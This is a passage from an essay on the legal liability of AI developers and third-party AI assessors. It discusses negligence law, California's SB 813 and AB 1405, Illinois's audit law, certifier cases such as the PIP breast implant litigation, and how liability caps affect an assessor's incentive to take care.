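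These objections are weaker against a narrow veto tied to a limit that everyone accepted beforehand. The dosing company and its laboratory could agree that no more than 1% of answers may be dangerous for any group of patients. They could also agree to keep the assistant switched off for any group where it exceeds that limit, until it passes a repeat test of 300 questions. Nobody would then have to decide, with a launch date approaching, whether 7% was acceptable. The company could deploy version 5 on the other wards if it met the limit there, while correcting its answers about kidney disease.

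## Whether approval should protect a firm in court, and what an assessor owes when it is wrong

Suppose the dosing company never makes such an agreement. In September, a nurse on a kidney ward follows version 5's advice and gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. The patient survives with permanent injuries and sues the company for $2 million. The March report on version 4 may affect who pays for the harm.

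### How an approval enters an injury case

Most claims like this one are for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In American law, the patient generally has to prove that the company had a duty to take care, that it didn't take enough, and that this caused the injury. The patient has to show only that each point is more likely true than not.

Under Judge Learned Hand's rough test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If testing version 5 would have cost $50,000 and had a 5% chance of preventing a $2 million injury, its expected benefit was $100,000, and the company was careless to skip it.

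An approval normally serves as evidence in such a case. The company's lawyers can use the March report to argue that managers had good reason to think the risk was small, and the patient's lawyers can reply that nobody had tested version 5. Even a company that follows the practice of its whole industry can lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm, because working radios would have warned the crews. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

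The laboratory's work can also help the patient. Its draft showed that all three dangerous answers concerned kidney disease, and the company had that breakdown removed. A jury could conclude from this that the company knew which patients were in danger. Fear of such evidence may discourage firms from commissioning candid reports, and hiring the assessor through a lawyer does not always keep a report secret. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give its customers' lawyers an outside report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it.

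A legislature can give an approval more weight than ordinary evidence. Suppose a state-designated certifier had extended its certificate to version 5 without a new test, and managers had done nothing after an engineer warned them in August about wrong doses for kidney patients.

| Legal effect of the certificate | How it works | What happens to the patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs it with everything else | The patient shows that nobody tested version 5 and that managers ignored a warning, and probably wins |
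| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the company took due care until the patient offers evidence against it | The engineer's warning reopens the question, if the patient's lawyers can find it |
| Full defence | The patient loses unless the company's misconduct was intentional | The warning shows carelessness but probably not intent, so the patient gets nothing |

A presumption of care can reduce a company's expected liability even though the patient already has to prove carelessness. The size of the reduction depends on how much evidence the patient needs to overcome the presumption. Suppose the patient has a 70% chance of winning if the court treats the certificate only as evidence, and a 60% chance under a weak presumption. The weak presumption then reduces the company's expected liability by about 14%. A presumption that only unusually strong proof can overcome might lower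 the patient's chance to 35%, which would halve the expected liability.

In the earlier model of a firm's spending on care, an approval reduces harm only if the assessor catches a larger share of harms than the share of liability the approval removes. An assessor who catches 60% of harms could justify either presumption, but not a full defence.

American law already gives medical device manufacturers more protection from lawsuits when their devices have passed a deeper review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval, which took the agency 1,200 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a procedure averaging 20 hours. The Court based these decisions on what each procedure required of the manufacturer, not on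 the hours spent. Still, a test of 600 questions is much closer to the quick procedure, and no government agency backs it.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

By March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten SB 813 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private certifiers of AI systems (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have been a full defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional.

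The defence covered both the developer of a certified system and the companies that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a fleet operator that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the operator or the developer. The bill's only penalty for the certifier was the loss of its designation. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general would have had no power to change their plans for assessing AI systems.

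In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the full defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. The presumption was weak because an injured person could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The engineer's warning would probably have been enough. The presumption was gone from the bill's provisions by January 2026, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), although a note on the bill's costs still described it.

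| Version | Who would oversee the assessors | Effect of an approval in an injury case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | The attorney general, with new rules on conflicts of interest | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special effect |
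| June 2026 | A seven-member commission that would also write safety standards | No special effect; the state endorses no AI system |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive; the state endorses no AI system |

The June version had two levels of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI. McNerney made changes in July, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, and the final version dropped the commission. The Senate approved the Assembly's last amendments 37 to 0.

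### The argument over a shield

Supporters of the original bill wanted to give companies a reason to accept voluntary outside scrutiny. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that the scheme would align safety, legal risk and business incentives. A group of academics and civil society experts added that independent specialists could update standards faster than a legislature could, and that companies needed legal clarity.

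A developer can plan if it knows what a certificate requires and what protection the certificate gives it in court. Under ordinary negligence law, one jury might decide that 600 test questions were enough and another that the company needed 6,000. A small developer cannot know in advance which jury it will face, so it may spend too much on testing or leave the market.

Fathom also stood to gain. It told the Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers. That estimate weakens the committee's objection that certifiers would lower their standards to win clients, because three or four certifiers might compete very little. But they could still be lenient, and injured people would have no other recourse.

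The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, thought companies already had the clarity they deserved. A company can tell a court that it met a good standard, and the court can accept this as proof of care. If the standard was poor, the injured person should be free to show it. The group's members have an obvious interest in keeping injury claims possible, but theirs is still the better argument while assessors lack agreed criteria. A court can examine the particular test and injury, whereas a legislature that protects certified firms has to decide how much a certificate should count before anyone has seen it.

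A coalition of technology and children's groups gave the hypothetical example of a certified armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. Under the original bill, the drone's developer would have kept its legal defence even if the attorney general had already begun to act against the certifier. The groups wanted the state to regulate AI directly, as it does other dangerous products.

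The industry association TechNet opposed the bill even when it contained the full defence, so the dispute was not simply between industry and consumers. TechNet objected partly because it thought companies would have too little say in the standards. In January 2026, after the presumption had been removed, it complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

Even if approval shields a company from lawsuits, a fund can compensate injured people. Since the 1980s, the United States has protected vaccine makers from most injury lawsuits and paid injured people from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund could pay the dosing patient, but it would not restore the company's incentive to take care unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

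### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405. Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, and SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nonetheless refers to California's "new audit requirements".

By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, and consider matters such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

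Under the clause on injury cases, the fact that someone has performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company can therefore cite such an audit, and a jury can still find the company careless. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, not that the company passed it, so an injured person could presumably rely on a bad result. The clause probably changes little, since a court could already have treated a good audit as relevant, but a future legislature could build a presumption on it more easily than it could create one from scratch.

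AB 1405 has stricter rules for the auditors themselves. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted terms:

- The audit report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in evidence or access.

- Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

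- Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone who had a major role in the audited work at the company must wait 12 months before joining the audit.

- The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this restriction, so an auditor can start job talks with the company as soon as the audit ends.

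The law also covers less than its name suggests. It applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it would probably exclude the dosing laboratory's 600 questions and most of the model evaluations that AI developers cite. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

California will say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, where a buyer is more likely to see it. Someone choosing software for a hospital may mistake the official number for an endorsement.

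When lawmakers debated the bills in July, no California law yet required an independent audit of an AI system. Four other AI bills had required one in earlier versions but not in their final form. The registry may therefore have little to regulate at first, though it could make a later audit requirement easier to pass.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a computing threshold. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first meets the thresholds if that is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the report to the state's emergency agency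 and attorney general.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer, that payment must not depend on the results, and that the auditor must see unredacted material where reasonably necessary. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor must sign it.

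An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer with a modest framework could pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework, even if its models were more dangerous. A clean report is therefore better evidence that a developer follows its own framework than that its models are safe.

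The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* offers no safe harbour. It leaves existing rights and remedies intact, so a person injured by a model can still sue for negligence. Only the attorney general can sue a developer merely for breaking the audit law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. These penalties apply only to the developer, even if the auditor was careless.

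Congress has been considering a more demanding version. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan says the bill would establish "real accountability" for the most powerful systems (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to engage one twice a year. The centre could suspend or revoke a licence and refer problems found in an audit to the US attorney general.

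The draft's penalties are much higher than those in Illinois. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. But the draft would suspend many state laws on AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considers it harmful on balance because it overrides so much state law. If Congress passed it as written, Illinois might lose its audits before the first one took place.

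Anthropic has proposed its own terms, which the Assembly privacy committee's analysis describes. In a June essay, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with releases blocked or reversed if models fell short of high safety standards. Under a framework that Anthropic published with the essay, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review saying whether they disagreed with its main claims. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic also wanted the government to explore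 licensing evaluators and to help fund them.

Without a licence to lose, a careless assessor would mainly have to fear a lawsuit.

### Who can sue the assessor

A company that receives a careless assessment can usually sue under its contract, though assessors often limit their liability to the amount of their fee. People outside the contract find it harder to sue. Their chances depend heavily on the kind of harm and on whom the assessor expected to rely on its work, as three disputes over a pair of shoes, a computer company and a breast implant show.

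In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation over shoes it had neither made nor sold. She said she had slipped on her kitchen floor in the new shoes, which were dangerously slippery on vinyl. Advertisements for the shoes carried the magazine's seal, and the magazine told readers it satisfied itself that such products were good. She alleged that it had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court allowed the claim because the publisher had used its reputation to help sell the shoes for its own profit.

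The court did not make the publisher responsible for every defect. Readers could expect the magazine to have examined samples and approved the general design, but not to have checked every pair. An AI assessor would find it harder to argue that it couldn't check every copy, since all copies of a model version have the same flaws. But if a dangerous answer appears only once in 10,000 questions, the assessor can fairly argue that a careful test might have missed it.

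Auditors of company accounts have more protection. Arthur Young, an accounting firm, approved the 1981 and 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983. Investors said the audit had missed serious errors, and a jury found the firm negligent. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court ruled that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Other people can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor meant it to influence the kind of transaction in which they relied on it.

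The court worried that an auditor could have to pay damages far beyond its share of the blame. The client prepares the accounts and knows the business, while the auditor sees only part of it and may be the only party with money left if the client goes bankrupt. The court also doubted that more liability would produce better audits, since auditors might instead raise prices or avoid risky clients.

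The dosing patient and the hospital would fare differently under the two rulings. The patient suffered a physical injury, as Hanberry did, and might be able to sue the laboratory if it carelessly approved version 5 and let the company advertise the approval. The hospital lost the money it spent on bad software, so under *Bily* it would have to show that the laboratory meant to influence purchases like its own. In the March engagement, nobody wrote down who the intended users were. Naming the hospitals would let readers know whom the report is for, but it would also make it easier for the hospitals to sue, so laboratories have a reason not to name them.

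### The breast implant litigation

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. PIP was able to sell them in Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system. The fraud came to light in 2010 after French inspectors visited the factory, and PIP soon went bankrupt. Many of the women then sued TÜV Rheinland.

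TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it too. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. It also had no specific duty to test the implants themselves. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000, argued that the certifier would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices.

In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left each country to decide whether a careless certifier must compensate patients.

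Courts in those countries then reached different results. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later in 2017. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. French courts disagreed for years before the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, by which time some of the women had waited more than a decade.

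The duty to follow up warning signs would suit AI assessors well, because they cannot check everything a developer does. If an assessor notices that an assistant's answers have changed since the first day of testing, it should ask whether the developer has swapped the model, and withhold approval until it gets a convincing answer. But an assessor that checks very little will see few warning signs, so courts or regulators also need to set a minimum amount of checking.

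The European Union tightened its rules for medical device certifiers in 2017. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, and must generally carry liability insurance. Fewer certifiers qualified, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines, partly because too many devices were waiting for certificates. Liability was not the main cause of the shortage, but the episode shows that stricter rules can quickly leave too few assessors to meet demand.

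### Making assessors careful without losing them

Suppose a laboratory charges $500,000 to assess a system that could cause $100 million of harm. A careful assessment costs the laboratory $150,000 more than a careless one. The chance that a court will later hold it liable is 2.5% if it is careless and 0.5% if it is careful.

| Most the laboratory can owe | Expected cost of a careless assessment | Expected cost of a careful one, including the extra work |
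|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $125,000 | $175,000 |
| $10 million | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| $100 million | $2.5 million | $650,000 |

With a liability cap of $5 million, carelessness costs the laboratory less than care. With no cap, the laboratory would be careful if it took the job, but its expected cost would exceed its fee, so it would have to charge much more or refuse. A cap of $10 million makes care worthwhile and lets the laboratory stay in business. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for AI, but they show that a cap can be too low as well as too high.

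In Germany, the auditor of a listed company used to owe at most €4 million for negligence. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 and its fraud became public, lawmakers raised the limit to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed it for gross negligence.

Caps make little difference to an assessor with little money. If the laboratory has only $1 million, it can't lose more than that, and carelessness is again the cheaper choice. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that the patient got paid. But an insured laboratory may take less care, unless the insurer inspects its work or raises its premium after a bad assessment. An insurer would also need data on how often AI assessors are wrong, and very little exists. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires auditors to carry insurance.

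Liability is poorly suited to evaluators who charge no fee. METR, for example, could face a ruinous claim over work that earned it nothing, and might reasonably stop publishing. The reasoning in *Hanberry* suggests basing liability on whether an assessor sells its approval for use in advertising. An assessor that does so profits from people's trust in that approval and should be liable for carelessness. This reason for liability does not apply to a researcher who publishes findings without endorsing anything.

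Deregistration threatens an assessor's future income, so it can work even if the assessor has few assets. It places little burden on honest assessors, and a regulator can act on a bad audit before anyone is hurt. But it doesn't compensate anyone, and it fails if nobody looks for bad audits, as in Gujarat. AB 1405 relies heavily on complaints from the public, who will rarely know that an auditor skipped a test. The auditor's employees are more likely to know, and the law protects them if they report it.

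Penalties for false statements are the least likely to drive good assessors away, because an assessor can avoid them by telling the truth. AB 1405 makes such penalties easier to apply by requiring a signed statement that the audit followed the law. They also have to be large enough to deter. TRUSTe sold seals to websites that met its privacy standards and said that it rechecked them every year. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check, which may well be less than it saved by not doing the work.

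Some industry groups that opposed AB 1405 still wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence as well as misconduct. A workable arrangement might make the dosing laboratory liable for up to $10 million for careless work, backed by insurance, with no cap if it knowingly reported a test it had not run. The patient would then have a claim against the laboratory as well as the company. If a legislature gave the company a legal shield because of the laboratory's certificate, the claim against the laboratory might be the only one left, and a $10 million cap would be too low for any accident that injured more than five such patients.
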